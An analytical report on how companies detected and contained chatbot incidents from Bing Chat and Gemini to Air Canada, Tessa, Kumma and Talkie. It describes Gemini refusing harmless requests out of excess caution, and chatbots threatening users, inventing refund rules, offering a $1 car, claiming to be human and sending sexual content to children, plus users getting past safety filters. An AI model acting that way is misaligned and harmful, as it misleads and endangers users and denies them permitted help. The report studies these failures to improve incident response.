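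Microsoft may have had a much earlier warning. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that on 23 November 2022, 76 days before the launch, a user in India complained on the company's support forum about insulting replies from a chatbot called Sydney. Microsoft later confirmed that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Mollman could not verify the replies, and the feature used earlier models, so this may not have been the same fault. Ben Schmidt, a data specialist who drew attention to the complaint, remarked that the Microsoft representative who answered it had no idea what was going on. If so, Microsoft seems to have failed to escalate the complaint to the people building the chatbot.

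Public reports soon followed. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* lists articles about the chatbot's behaviour from 14, 15 and 16 February. A little over a week after launch, Microsoft acknowledged the problem in a review of the first seven days, published in its blog series *The new Bing & Edge*. Microsoft reported that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up, but that sessions of 15 or more questions could become repetitive or provoke replies in a tone it had not designed.

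The company gave two likely causes: in very long sessions the model could become confused about which question it was answering, and it sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. Both depend on the conversation history. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), each time a user wrote, the software sent the model the new message, the recent conversation, the system prompt and the top search results. A hostile exchange could therefore influence the next reply, which then became part of the history and could influence later replies until the history was cleared.

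On 17 February, ten days after launch, Microsoft capped Bing Chat at five turns per session and 50 per day, as announced in the next post in its *The new Bing & Edge* series. A turn is one question and its reply. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic with an empty history. Microsoft had described trouble at 15 or more questions, so the five-turn cap left a wide margin. Salmani and Lewis's later results suggest that this margin may have been necessary.

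The daily cap is harder to explain, because a user who starts ten five-turn conversations has no more history in any of them than a user who starts one. Microsoft did not give a separate reason for it. The cap may have discouraged people from trying to provoke the chatbot all day, but it also limited normal use.

Microsoft also restricted some topics. Mollman found that the chatbot now politely declined to continue when asked about its feelings or about Sydney. Microsoft never published the rate of hostile replies before and after these changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the cap achieved on its own. The cap could not prevent harmful replies that drew on text from the web. A few days before it was introduced, a user who had published Bing Chat's system prompt asked the chatbot for its opinion of them. It searched the web, found the user's posts about it and produced a threatening reply.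 Clearing the conversation would not have removed those posts from the search results.

#### What users lost

Microsoft justified the cap by saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If a turn counts as two messages, 50 messages are 25 turns, so the 1% leaves out users whose conversations ran from six to 24 turns. The cap affected these users too, and Microsoft did not say how many there were.

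Users complained almost at once. The following Tuesday, 21 February, Microsoft raised the limits slightly, to six turns per session and 60 per day. In the announcement, part of its series *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft attributed the original cap to "a handful of cases" and said many users wanted longer chats back. It also promised that normal searches would soon stop counting towards the daily chat total.

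Microsoft raised the chat limits further over the next few months. The March figures in the table come from Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session*, Digital Trends, Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023), which relayed announcements by Microsoft managers on Twitter.

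| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February (launch) | No cap | No cap |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |
| Start of June | 30 | 300 |

Digital Trends reports that the session limit fell from eight to six before it rose to ten. In its early March release notes, Microsoft announced a counter under each reply, so that users could see when a conversation was about to end, and a choice between precise, balanced and creative tones. Microsoft also said it had improved some behaviour that made replies seem defensive or adversarial.

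It is hard to say when Bing Chat recovered. By the end of March, about seven weeks after launch, users could hold conversations of 20 turns, longer than the length at which Microsoft had first described trouble. The cap reached 30 at the start of June, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. Microsoft said the new limit also let users resume conversations that had reached the old one, so by then the company was willing to let the model continue from a fairly long history. But the preview had started without a cap, so the June change did not fully restore the original service.

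These measures did not end hostile replies permanently. In February 2024, users again published threatening output from the chatbot, which Microsoft had renamed Copilot. The company attributed the output to deliberate attempts to bypass the safety filters.

#### Whether testing could have found the fault

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such behaviour would be impossible to discover in the lab. The company itself said only that internal testing would not typically have included such long and intricate sessions, although testers had worked with the model for months and had tried to provoke harmful responses from both the model and the finished product.

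By April, Microsoft was describing a test system in which a program played a user in conversations with Bing Chat. GPT-4 then labelled harmful content in them, using guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely agreed with those of human reviewers. Microsoft did not say how long these conversations were, but if the program can play an insistent user for 20 turns, it should find at least some of the hostile replies that journalists found. Long conversations are fairly easy to anticipate, even though real users will always try things that testers have not thought of.

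### Gemini's images of people, February 2024

Google added image generation to the Gemini app at the start of February 2024, using a model called Imagen 2. Some of its pictures of historical people were plainly false. Gizmodo (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and an apparent refusal to generate images of white people. An inaccurate picture of a Viking is mostly an embarrassment, but showing members of a group the Nazis persecuted as Nazi soldiers can cause real offence.

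The pictures went viral in the week of 19 February. Google at first promised to fix the feature while leaving it on, according to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. On Thursday 22 February, about three weeks after launch, it stopped Gemini from generating images of people. How long Google took to detect the problem is unknown, but it evidently knew by the time it promised a fix earlier that week.

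The next day, Google published an explanation by a senior vice president, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Raghavan wrote that engineers had adjusted the feature to show a range of people and to avoid known failures of image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people. Someone who asks for a picture of football players, for example, probably doesn't want all of them to have the same ethnicity. But the adjustment did not account for requests where a range would clearly be wrong. If someone asks for soldiers of a particular army and year, history limits which ethnicities an accurate picture can show, even if the request doesn't mention any.

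The model's excessive caution made this worse. Raghavan wrote that over time it became far more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless requests as sensitive. A user who got an inaccurate historical picture might try again, naming the ethnicity they wanted, and be refused. That combination helps explain why many people thought Google was deliberately excluding white people, which Raghavan denied.

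The explanation is clearer than Microsoft's account of Tay, but it leaves out details that matter for incident response. "Tuning" could refer to training, the system prompt or another part of the product, and these take very different amounts of time to change. Raghavan also didn't explain how the model became more cautious over time. Google may have had no good version to return to, since the feature was only three weeks old. Removing the adjustments could have brought back the failures they were meant to prevent.

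Raghavan promised extensive testing before the function returned. Google began restoring it at the end of August 2024, about six months after the pause, starting with paying subscribers. Other users waited longer, but could still chat with Gemini and generate pictures without people in them.

### Withdrawal, usage limits and a feature pause compared

| | Tay | Bing Chat | Gemini images |
|---|---|---|---|
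| Main containment measure | Full withdrawal | Cap on turns | Pause on images of people |
| Launch to detection | Less than 16 hours | Little over a week at most | About three weeks at most |
| Launch to containment | About 16 hours | 10 days | About three weeks |
| Launch to recovery | Never returned | About seven weeks to reach 20 turns, nearly four months to reach 30 | Nearly seven months for the first users |

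Tay posted in public, where anyone could see the problem within hours, while Bing Chat and Gemini showed their output to one user at a time, and the public heard about it only when users shared it. Tay's quick containment therefore doesn't show that a full withdrawal is faster to carry out than a cap or a pause. Microsoft took about three days to impose the cap on Bing Chat after the hostile replies became news. On the morning of 17 February, Prakash (2023) reported in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* that the company was considering limits, and they took effect the same day. Most of the delay seems to have come from noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

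The companies also had different amounts to lose from a withdrawal. Few people depended on Tay, so Microsoft could withdraw it with little disruption to users. Bing Chat was part of Microsoft's attempt to overtake Google in search, and withdrawing it would have deprived everyone in the preview of a useful service over a fault that mostly affected long conversations. The cap on conversation length suited that fault quite well, but it would have been useless against Gemini's, which could appear in the first picture. Google could, however, disable images of people separately, so it kept most of the app running.

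A cap on conversation length keeps the service in use, so the company can keep learning from it. But Microsoft could not learn from five-turn conversations what happens at turn 15. It had to raise the cap to find out, and raising it in small steps meant that it could stop if hostile replies returned. Google switched off Gemini's generation of images of people and had to rely on its own tests for six months, but during that time nobody received a false picture of a person from Gemini.

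Scott called Tay a catalyst for Microsoft's later safety work. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the standing incident response programme that the company had by 2026. Microsoft's lesson from Tay was largely about hostile users. Bing Chat could fail just because a conversation ran long enough, so a safeguard against coordinated abuse would not necessarily have caught its failures.

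## Customer service chatbots: DPD, a Chevrolet dealership and Air Canada

Microsoft and Google build AI systems, so they had engineers who could look for the fault. A parcel firm or a car dealership may have bought its chatbot from a supplier and know little about how it works. But it can usually switch the chatbot off and keep operating, because the chatbot isn't what it sells.

### DPD, January 2024

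Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was using delivery firm DPD's support chat to look for a missing parcel. He told Sky News that the chatbot could neither tell him anything about the parcel nor pass him on to a human (Boyle, 2024, *DPD customer service chatbot swears and says company is 'worst delivery firm'*). So he tried to find out what it could do, and at his request it told a joke, wrote poems about DPD's poor service and swore.

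Beauchamp posted about it on X on 18 January 2024 (HRD, *AI chatbot calls DPD 'worst delivery firm in the world'*). One post drew 800,000 views in 24 hours, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. DPD said in a short statement that an error had occurred "after a system update yesterday" and that it had immediately disabled the AI part of the chat.

The word "yesterday" in DPD's statement helps date the response. Beauchamp's conversation took place by 18 January, so DPD must have written the statement by 19 January, and the AI was off by then. Containment therefore took effect no later than the day after the post. DPD's claim that it acted "immediately" is harder to check, because the company didn't say when it learned of the problem, and the BBC notes that the story had spread before DPD made the change.

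DPD is the only public source of information about the cause. The company didn't say what the update had changed, and no outsider has shown that the chatbot would have refused to swear before the update. DPD also said it had run an AI element in the chat successfully for years, while Beauchamp wrote that the company had replaced its customer service chat with an AI. Both statements could be true if the update replaced an older, more limited program with a generative model, though this is a guess.

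DPD restricted one feature and kept the rest of its customer service. People with a tracking number could still reach human staff by phone or on WhatsApp. DPD's statement gave no date for the AI's return, so the recovery time is unknown.

The swearing mainly embarrassed DPD, since Beauchamp had asked for it. The missing handover to a human was probably the worse fault for customers, and DPD's explanation didn't mention it. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

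### The Chevrolet dealership, December 2023

A month before the DPD incident, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, found that its chatbot would talk about much more than cars. OpenAI provided the model, the software firm Fullpath turned it into a product for car dealers, and the dealership put it on its site. Fullpath handled nearly all of the incident response.

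According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), a software engineer named Chris White was browsing for a car on Saturday 16 December when he saw that the dealership's chat window was "powered by ChatGPT". To see how general it was, he asked for a short computer program, and the chatbot wrote one. White posted screenshots on Mastodon, and hours later somebody copied them to X, where they went viral. More people then tried the chatbot, and one got it to agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1 and to call the offer legally binding.

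On Sunday, Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, received an automatic alert about unusual traffic on a client's website. Moments later an employee shared a tweet about the chatbot, and Fullpath quickly shut it down on that dealer's site. This was good monitoring by the standards of these cases, but the alert measured the number of visitors, not what the chatbot wrote, so it would not have gone off for White's conversation the day before or for a chatbot that gave one in ten shoppers the wrong price without increasing traffic.

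Horwitz estimated that several hundred dealers used the product. Fullpath left the other chatbots running and released an update meant to recognise and ban pranksters. About a day after the first reports, The Autopian tested some of the chatbots and found that they refused anything unrelated to cars. Its article *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot* reports that one at another dealership also refused to sell an electric Blazer for $1. Like replaying a prompt, a few refusals are weak evidence that a fix works.

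The dealership seems to have known very little. A salesperson told Business Insider that staff were aware of strange activity on the website and that the marketing team was in meetings all day on Monday. General Motors, which makes Chevrolets, responded with a general remark about the opportunities of generative AI. A vendor that monitors hundreds of sites is well placed to notice problems and act on them, but the dealer then depends on the vendor to do both. Vendors and other suppliers can also switch off a product that a client would rather keep.

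Fullpath said that people had made more than 3,000 attempts to misuse the chatbot over the weekend, that it had thwarted every one, and that no dealership data had leaked. It can't have thwarted every attempt if the screenshots are genuine. Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused, but Fullpath is the only source for the total and for the claim that no data leaked. A single screenshot was enough to make the news, and refusing 99% of 3,000 attempts would still have left 30 successes.

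Nobody got a Tahoe for $1. Business Insider and Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* both said the offer wasn't legally binding. That was the journalists' view, not a court's, but it is very likely right, because courts don't normally enforce a bargain when the buyer knows the seller can't have meant it. A customer who asks a sensible question and gets a believable answer has a much stronger case.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

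Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the date the airline issued their ticket. The reply linked to a page on Air Canada's site with the correct rule, which excluded requests made after the trip.

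The dispute went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided it from documents alone. His decision (2024 BCCRT 149) contains an unusually complete timeline. Amounts are in Canadian dollars.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 November 2022 | The chatbot gives the wrong rule. Moffatt buys a ticket to Toronto for $794.98. By phone, an employee puts the bereavement fare at about $380 each way |
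| 16 November 2022 | Moffatt buys the return ticket for $845.38 |
| 17 November 2022 | Moffatt applies for the reduced fare |
| 5 February 2023 | After weeks of emails, Moffatt sends a screenshot of the chatbot's reply |
| 8 February 2023 | An employee admits that the chatbot used "misleading words" and notes the problem so that the airline can update it |
| 14 February 2024 | The tribunal orders Air Canada to pay |

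Air Canada acknowledged the error 89 days after the chatbot made it. The true time to detect may be much longer, since nobody outside the company knows when the chatbot first gave this answer or how many other customers received it. An employee replied only three days after Moffatt sent the screenshot, but the employee's admission didn't lead to a refund, and another year passed before the ruling. Air Canada said it had offered a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, which Moffatt did not accept.

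The complaint raised two separate problems, that a customer had lost money and that the chatbot might be misleading others. The employee noted the second, but the decision doesn't record whether Air Canada ever corrected the chatbot, so the time to containment can't be determined from it.

#### The defence and the ruling

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but gave no reason. Rivers summarised this as a suggestion that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "a separate legal entity" is Rivers's description of what the argument implied, though later reports often attribute it to the airline. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on its website, and relied on contract terms that it never submitted as evidence.

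In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements: the company owed the customer a duty of care, it said something untrue or misleading, it did so negligently, the customer reasonably relied on what it said, and the customer suffered a loss as a result.

The duty followed from the relationship between a business and its customer. The statement was plainly misleading, and Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. On reliance, Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was right and another wrong, or have to check one against the other. The loss was the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare, because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

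The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. (The damages seem to contain two slips of $10 each. The ticket prices and taxes listed in the decision give $670.88.)

#### How far the ruling reaches

The case was probably not a ruling on generative AI, although many people took it as one. An Air Canada spokesperson said the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. This is again the company's own statement, and the tribunal heard no evidence on how the chatbot worked. If it is true, the wrong answer was most likely stored text that somebody could have corrected in minutes.

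Sookman (2024), a technology lawyer, read the decision as a small step from earlier cases in which courts had held companies liable for their pre-programmed tools. The decision also comes from a small claims tribunal, which is unlikely to settle the law on AI. Sookman told National Magazine that a customer who knows AI systems make things up may find it harder to prove that relying on one was reasonable. This matters for chatbots that open with a warning about possible mistakes. It is also unclear whether a vendor that supplied a faulty chatbot owes anything to a customer with whom it has no contract. But Rivers's reasoning depended on the answer being on the company's website and not on the software that produced it, so it would apply equally to a company in Air Canada's position that used a generative chatbot.

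### BMW Toronto, June 2026

A dispute over a used car shows why a wrong offer can be harder to enforce than wrong advice. Zack Giacomelli asked BMW Toronto whether it would buy back his 2021 BMW X3, which had developed serious problems. "Quinn from BMW Toronto" texted him an offer of $27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his car loan. When Giacomelli asked for $28,500, Quinn replied that this seemed reasonable and that the team would consider it, and proposed an appointment for that afternoon.

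Then a salesperson called to withdraw the offer, saying that Quinn was a chatbot that had made a mistake and that the dealership would pay only $20,000. The dealership agreed to honour the original sum after the broadcaster CBC contacted it, according to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (2026).

Jalopnik took the Air Canada ruling to mean that Canadian law was on Giacomelli's side. The Used Car Dealers Association of Ontario (UCDA) disagreed in *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*. It argued that there was no contract, because a counteroffer rejects the original offer, and the dealership withdrew that offer before Giacomelli accepted it. It added that Ontario law requires a written, signed contract, and that salespeople must register with OMVIC, the province's regulator, which a chatbot can't do.

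The association speaks for dealers, but its point about the counteroffer is ordinary contract law and would also apply to a human salesperson. The Air Canada ruling doesn't change that, because Moffatt had spent money relying on the chatbot's answer, while Giacomelli still had his car when the salesperson called. If Giacomelli had sold it elsewhere at a loss or bought another because of the offer, he might have had a claim like Moffatt's. The case never reached a court, and the association thought the dealership had paid to undo the bad publicity.

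The dealership's account of the cause is also untested. Its sales manager said that a human employee's miscommunication had led Quinn to treat the loan balance as the purchase price, and that Quinn was programmed only to relay offers made by people. The messages about the counteroffer look much like negotiation, so either the limits were looser than the manager believed or the chatbot didn't stay within them. The dealership promised that only human employees would present offers in future, and that it would tell customers clearly when they were dealing with AI. The first promise is a sensible feature restriction, because checking one number takes a person much less time than handling the whole conversation.

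### Embarrassing replies and believable ones

DPD and Fullpath acted within about a day of the first viral posts, while Air Canada took almost three months to acknowledge a wrong answer that cost a customer hundreds of dollars. Strange replies get noticed quickly because anyone can see that something is wrong and people enjoy sharing them. A false refund rule is harder to notice because it looks just like a true one. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) notes that customers treat a policy invented by a chatbot as real when it comes through a company's own support channel. They discover the mistake only when they try to use the policy, and some will assume they misunderstood and give up.

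Both kinds of error occurred at the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths in early 2026. Its shopping assistant, Olive, had been in use since 2018, and in January the company expanded it with Google's Gemini model, according to Roche (2026), in *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses*. By late February, customers were reporting that Olive claimed to be a real person and talked about memories of its mother. Woolworths told Agence France-Presse, in a report carried by the Daily Tribune (2026), that an employee had written the replies about birthdays several years earlier, before the Gemini model was added. The company said it had recently removed them because of customer feedback.

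If Woolworths is right, restricting the new model would not have stopped these replies. The company didn't explain why old scripts suddenly drew complaints. Lines that once seemed playful may have become unsettling when the rest of the assistant sounded more human.

The University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) reports that further testing also found Olive giving wrong prices for basic items, a fault that got much less attention. Uri Gal, the information systems professor who wrote the article, suggested that the assistant was too weakly connected to current price data. That explanation comes from outside the company and may be wrong. The wrong prices matter more than the talk of a mother, which hardly anyone would believe, because they can mislead a shopper on a tight budget who may never find out.

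Companies therefore have to look for believable errors themselves, and reading random conversations is a slow way to do it. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 2,000 contains a false refund rule. Staff who read 100 random conversations a week have about a 5% chance of seeing an example that week. If refunds come up in 1% of conversations and all the errors are in those, one refund conversation in 20 is wrong, and staff who read 100 of them have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. Any error that clusters in one topic gives a similar result. Staff need to check the answers against the real policy, because the false ones will sound fine.

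A company can also ask its chatbot about each company policy and compare the answers with the official text. If Air Canada's chatbot gave a stored reply, one such question would have exposed the error. Testing a generative chatbot requires asking the same question many times, in different wordings, and again after every update.

Complaints can also reveal incidents, provided they reach someone who can act on them. Moffatt's screenshot went to an employee handling a refund, who had to pass the problem on. A runbook could instruct customer service staff to treat any complaint that quotes the chatbot as a possible incident and send it straight to the team that runs the chatbot, regardless of any decision about a refund.

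## Containment by suppliers and app stores: Tessa, the Kumma toy bear and Talkie

The team that runs a chatbot may work for a different company from the one whose name is on it. This arrangement can work well, as when Fullpath shut down the Chevrolet dealership's chatbot while the dealership seems to have known very little. It works less well when the supplier caused the fault, or when the public-facing company doesn't act and only a supplier or an app store can step in.

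### Tessa, May 2023

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to people at risk of an eating disorder. A team led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, had designed it to choose from prewritten replies, so it could give a reply that didn't fit what a user had said, but it couldn't compose new advice. In a trial with 700 women, those who used Tessa became less worried about their weight and shape than those who did not.

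In 2022, Cass, the company that hosted Tessa, added what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, described to NPR as an enhanced question and answer feature, as part of a system upgrade. The feature used generative AI, which allowed Tessa to write new replies. The trial results did not show whether those replies were safe.

On 29 May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, posted on Instagram that Tessa had given her advice on losing weight, including how far to cut her calories. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse, but it would have looked ordinary on a fitness website, so a general content filter would probably have let it through.

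A NEDA executive publicly called Maxwell's account a lie, then deleted the comment after seeing her screenshots, the Daily Dot reported. The next day NEDA announced that Tessa might have given harmful information and took the chatbot down. Containment came about a day after Maxwell's post, but at least about five months after the upgrade. NPR reported that the head of another eating disorders charity had noticed diet-focused replies from Tessa the previous autumn. The denial probably delayed containment by only hours, but a company that disputes a complaint before reading its own logs could easily lose days.

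Cass and NEDA disagreed about who knew of the change. Rauws told NPR the change was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Both accounts could be true, since a contract can entitle a customer to upgrades without requiring the vendor to describe each one. The contract isn't public, so outsiders can't check.

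NEDA was also closing its human helpline that week. It had said Tessa was not a replacement for the helpline, but people seeking support lost both within days. NEDA could no longer hand users over to staff, the usual fallback for a chatbot.

### Kumma, November 2025

Kumma is a teddy bear with a speaker and microphone, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. It sends a child's words over the internet to a language model and speaks the reply. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested the bear for its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, published on 13 November. The default model at the time of testing was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kumma told the testers where to find dangerous household objects. It also discussed sexual topics in detail and introduced some of them itself.

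PIRG found that the safeguards of the toys it tested weakened in longer conversations of ten minutes to an hour. The testers were adults who deliberately raised difficult subjects, so the results don't show how often a child would hear harmful replies. But young children do ask about matches, and they may play with a talking bear for much longer than ten minutes.

FoloToy stopped selling Kumma within days and announced an internal safety audit. OpenAI told PIRG that it had suspended the developer for violating its policies. Stopping sales protects families who haven't bought the bear but doesn't affect bears already sold, whereas a suspension cuts those off from OpenAI's models too. However, FoloToy's software let owners choose among models, and a toymaker can connect its products to another provider.

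Less than two weeks after the report, FoloToy was selling Kumma again. It said that it had strengthened content moderation after a week of review and testing, and had delivered the changes through its cloud system, so they should have reached bears already sold. Futurism reported that Kumma's owners could now choose OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models. OpenAI may have lifted the suspension, or FoloToy may have been accessing the models another way.

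FoloToy did not publish the audit's test results. A convincing retest would have to repeat the long conversations. To be 95% confident that fewer than one hour-long conversation in 50 still produced harmful output, testers would need about 150 conversations with none. That would take more than six days of continuous play with one bear, though a program imitating a child could run many conversations at once. A one-week audit could have included such a test only if FoloToy had planned for it.

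Online marketplaces can also stop sales. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) describes a plush rabbit for toddlers that gave sexualised responses, one of at least 28 AI toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. Removing that many toys one at a time will be slow. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that 52 MPs and peers have called for AI chatbot toys to stay off sale until they are proved safe.

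### Talkie, November 2026

Talkie lets users chat with AI characters by text or voice, often with romantic undertones. Its developer, the Shanghai company MiniMax, also trains AI models, so no outside model provider could cut it off. On 25 November 2026, Australia's ABC and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, reported that the characters had sent sexual and abusive messages to children. Apple removed the app from its App Store worldwide, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026).

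Reports disagree about when Apple removed Talkie from the App Store. AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026) gives 25 November, and Caixin's *MiniMax聊天应用因“色情内容”遭苹果下架* (2026) gives 26 November. Sina's *AI 伴侣翻车！苹果全球下架 MiniMax 旗下 Talkie* (2026) reports that journalists gave Apple their evidence on 17 November and that the app was gone the next day. Faisal (2026), in *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation*, cites a tracking service that recorded the app's disappearance from all 51 national storefronts between 17 and 18 November. The earlier date is more convincing because the tracking data match the journalists' account, and the later dates are when the news came out.

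Apple therefore seems to have acted within about a day of receiving the evidence. It had much longer to find the problem itself, because Talkie launched in 2023. Australia's Herald Sun had already reported a mother's complaint that a character made sexual suggestions to her 13-year-old daughter and asked for pictures.

#### What existing users could still do

Apple's removal stopped new downloads, but copies already on iPhones kept working, according to Faisal, and anyone could still use the website. When Talkie disappeared from the US App Store earlier, in 2024, people who had already downloaded it could also still use it, Chen reported in *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store*. MiniMax released a new version in 2025.

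Removing Talkie from the App Store also meant that MiniMax could no longer send a corrected version to iPhones that still had the app, because iPhone apps get their updates through the store. MiniMax could still change the characters, because their replies come from its servers. Talkie had about 11 million monthly users across the app and website in October 2026, but it is unknown how many used an iPhone and how many of those iPhone users were children.

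Google left Talkie in its Play store, where it had more than 50 million downloads, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). Kowalski (2026) reports in *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store* that the US listing still rated the app "Teen" on 28 November. The Express Tribune instead reports an 18+ rating in both stores, possibly because the rating differs between countries.

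Age ratings did little to keep children off Talkie. The App Store already rated it 18+, but users stated their own age. A survey by Australia's online safety regulator, cited by Sina, found that about 50,000 Australians aged 10 to 17 had used the app. Since 16 November, Apple has been asking developers to declare whether their apps offer romantic or sexual virtual companions, and those that do must be rated at least 18+, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Sets 18+ Minimum for Apps With Dating or Relationship Features* (2026). That rule would not have kept children off Talkie, which already had the required rating.

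Google sometimes removes AI apps after outside reports. In June 2025 it withdrew the image generator SeaArt after journalists found child abuse content on it, according to the Pulitzer Center (2025). In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found more than 100 apps for making fake nude images in Apple's and Google's app stores, and each company removed more than two dozen after hearing about them. The group's *Dangerous by Design* describes a later check, after which Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. Both stores seem to depend heavily on journalists and campaigners to find such apps.

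#### How MiniMax responded

MiniMax did not respond to questions from the ABC or Caixin. In 2024 it had at least told users that the problem was due to "technical reasons" and that it would fix it soon, though Faisal says Apple had removed the app for objectionable content made by users. Without a statement from MiniMax, outsiders cannot tell whether it has changed the characters' behaviour since Apple acted.

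It may have had little reason to. Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, brought in more than 60% of MiniMax's income in 2024. According to Faisal's summary of the investigation, internal documents contained instructions for engineers to penalise chatbots in testing if they failed to keep a conversation going, and published code contained instructions for characters to be "close, protective, and possessive". If so, some of the harmful behaviour came from features MiniMax wanted, and correcting it would probably reduce the time people spend on the app. An outside party that can withdraw a product is most useful in this situation, even if its reach is limited.

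### Character.AI's restriction for under-18s

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI, an American competitor of Talkie, announced that it would itself bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. It first limited these conversations to two hours a day, then reduced the limit until the full ban began on 25 November. Those users could still read their old conversations and make videos and images in the app.

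The restriction took 27 days from announcement to full effect, but the company had known of serious allegations for much longer. A 14-year-old boy in Florida had died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of its characters, and his mother sued in October 2024. That December Character.AI introduced a separate model and stricter filters for teenagers. The full restriction came 13 months after the lawsuit. (The company and Google settled the case in January 2026.)

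Character.AI could apply its restriction to accounts, so it covered the website, iPhones and Android phones, including copies of the app installed years earlier. Adults could still use the service. Apple could do none of this with Talkie, since a store can only decide whether to offer the app. The weakness of an account restriction is that the company has to work out who is under 18. Character.AI said it would estimate users' ages and check some of them with outside tools, which is stricter than asking for a date of birth but will still miss some children.

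The gradual reduction is harder to judge. It exposed teenagers to the same risks for almost four more weeks, but losing a companion overnight can also hurt. A primary school teacher told the Herald Sun about a boy who came to school distraught because his mother had deleted Talkie, and with it "his girlfriend". A company that removes a companion feature should expect some users to react this way, and should show them where to find a person to talk to. If a character is encouraging self-harm, though, the company should stop it immediately.

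Stopping new conversations also leaves the old ones in storage. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its users' chat histories became an asset it might sell. By late November, 42 attorneys general had asked the bankruptcy court to block the sale, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026). Companies need these records to investigate harm and answer lawsuits, which is a reason to schedule their deletion rather than keep them indefinitely. Setting a date is easier before the company runs out of money.

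### What each measure stops and leaves running

A deployer's software sends requests to a provider's model through an application programming interface (API). If the provider suspends API access, the model's replies stop, whereas an app store controls only how people get the app.

| Measure | Speed in the case | Whom it reaches | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off a hosted chatbot (Tessa) | About a day after the public complaint | All of its users | The vendor's chatbots for other clients |
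| Suspending API access (Kumma) | Days after the report | Every product on the suspended account, including toys already sold | The same product, if it can use another model |
| Removing an app from a store (Talkie) | About a day after Apple received the evidence | New users of that store | Installed copies, the website, other stores |
| Restricting an age group (Character.AI) | 27 days after the announcement | Users the company identifies as minors | Access for minors it takes for adults |

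The first three measures can take effect within minutes once someone decides to use them, so the times in the table mostly reflect how long people took to decide. In all these cases, outsiders prompted the action, whether a user, a consumer group, journalists or a grieving parent. Suppliers and stores are poorly placed to notice harmful conversations themselves. Apple doesn't see what Talkie's servers send, and a model provider that monitors its API may not know that the user is a toddler.

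An API suspension can also stop products that had no part in the incident. OpenAI's suspension applied to the developer rather than to one bear. If a company uses the same account for a toy and for a tool that helps nurses, both may stop. Deployers can reduce this risk by giving each product its own account or key, if the provider is willing to suspend them separately.

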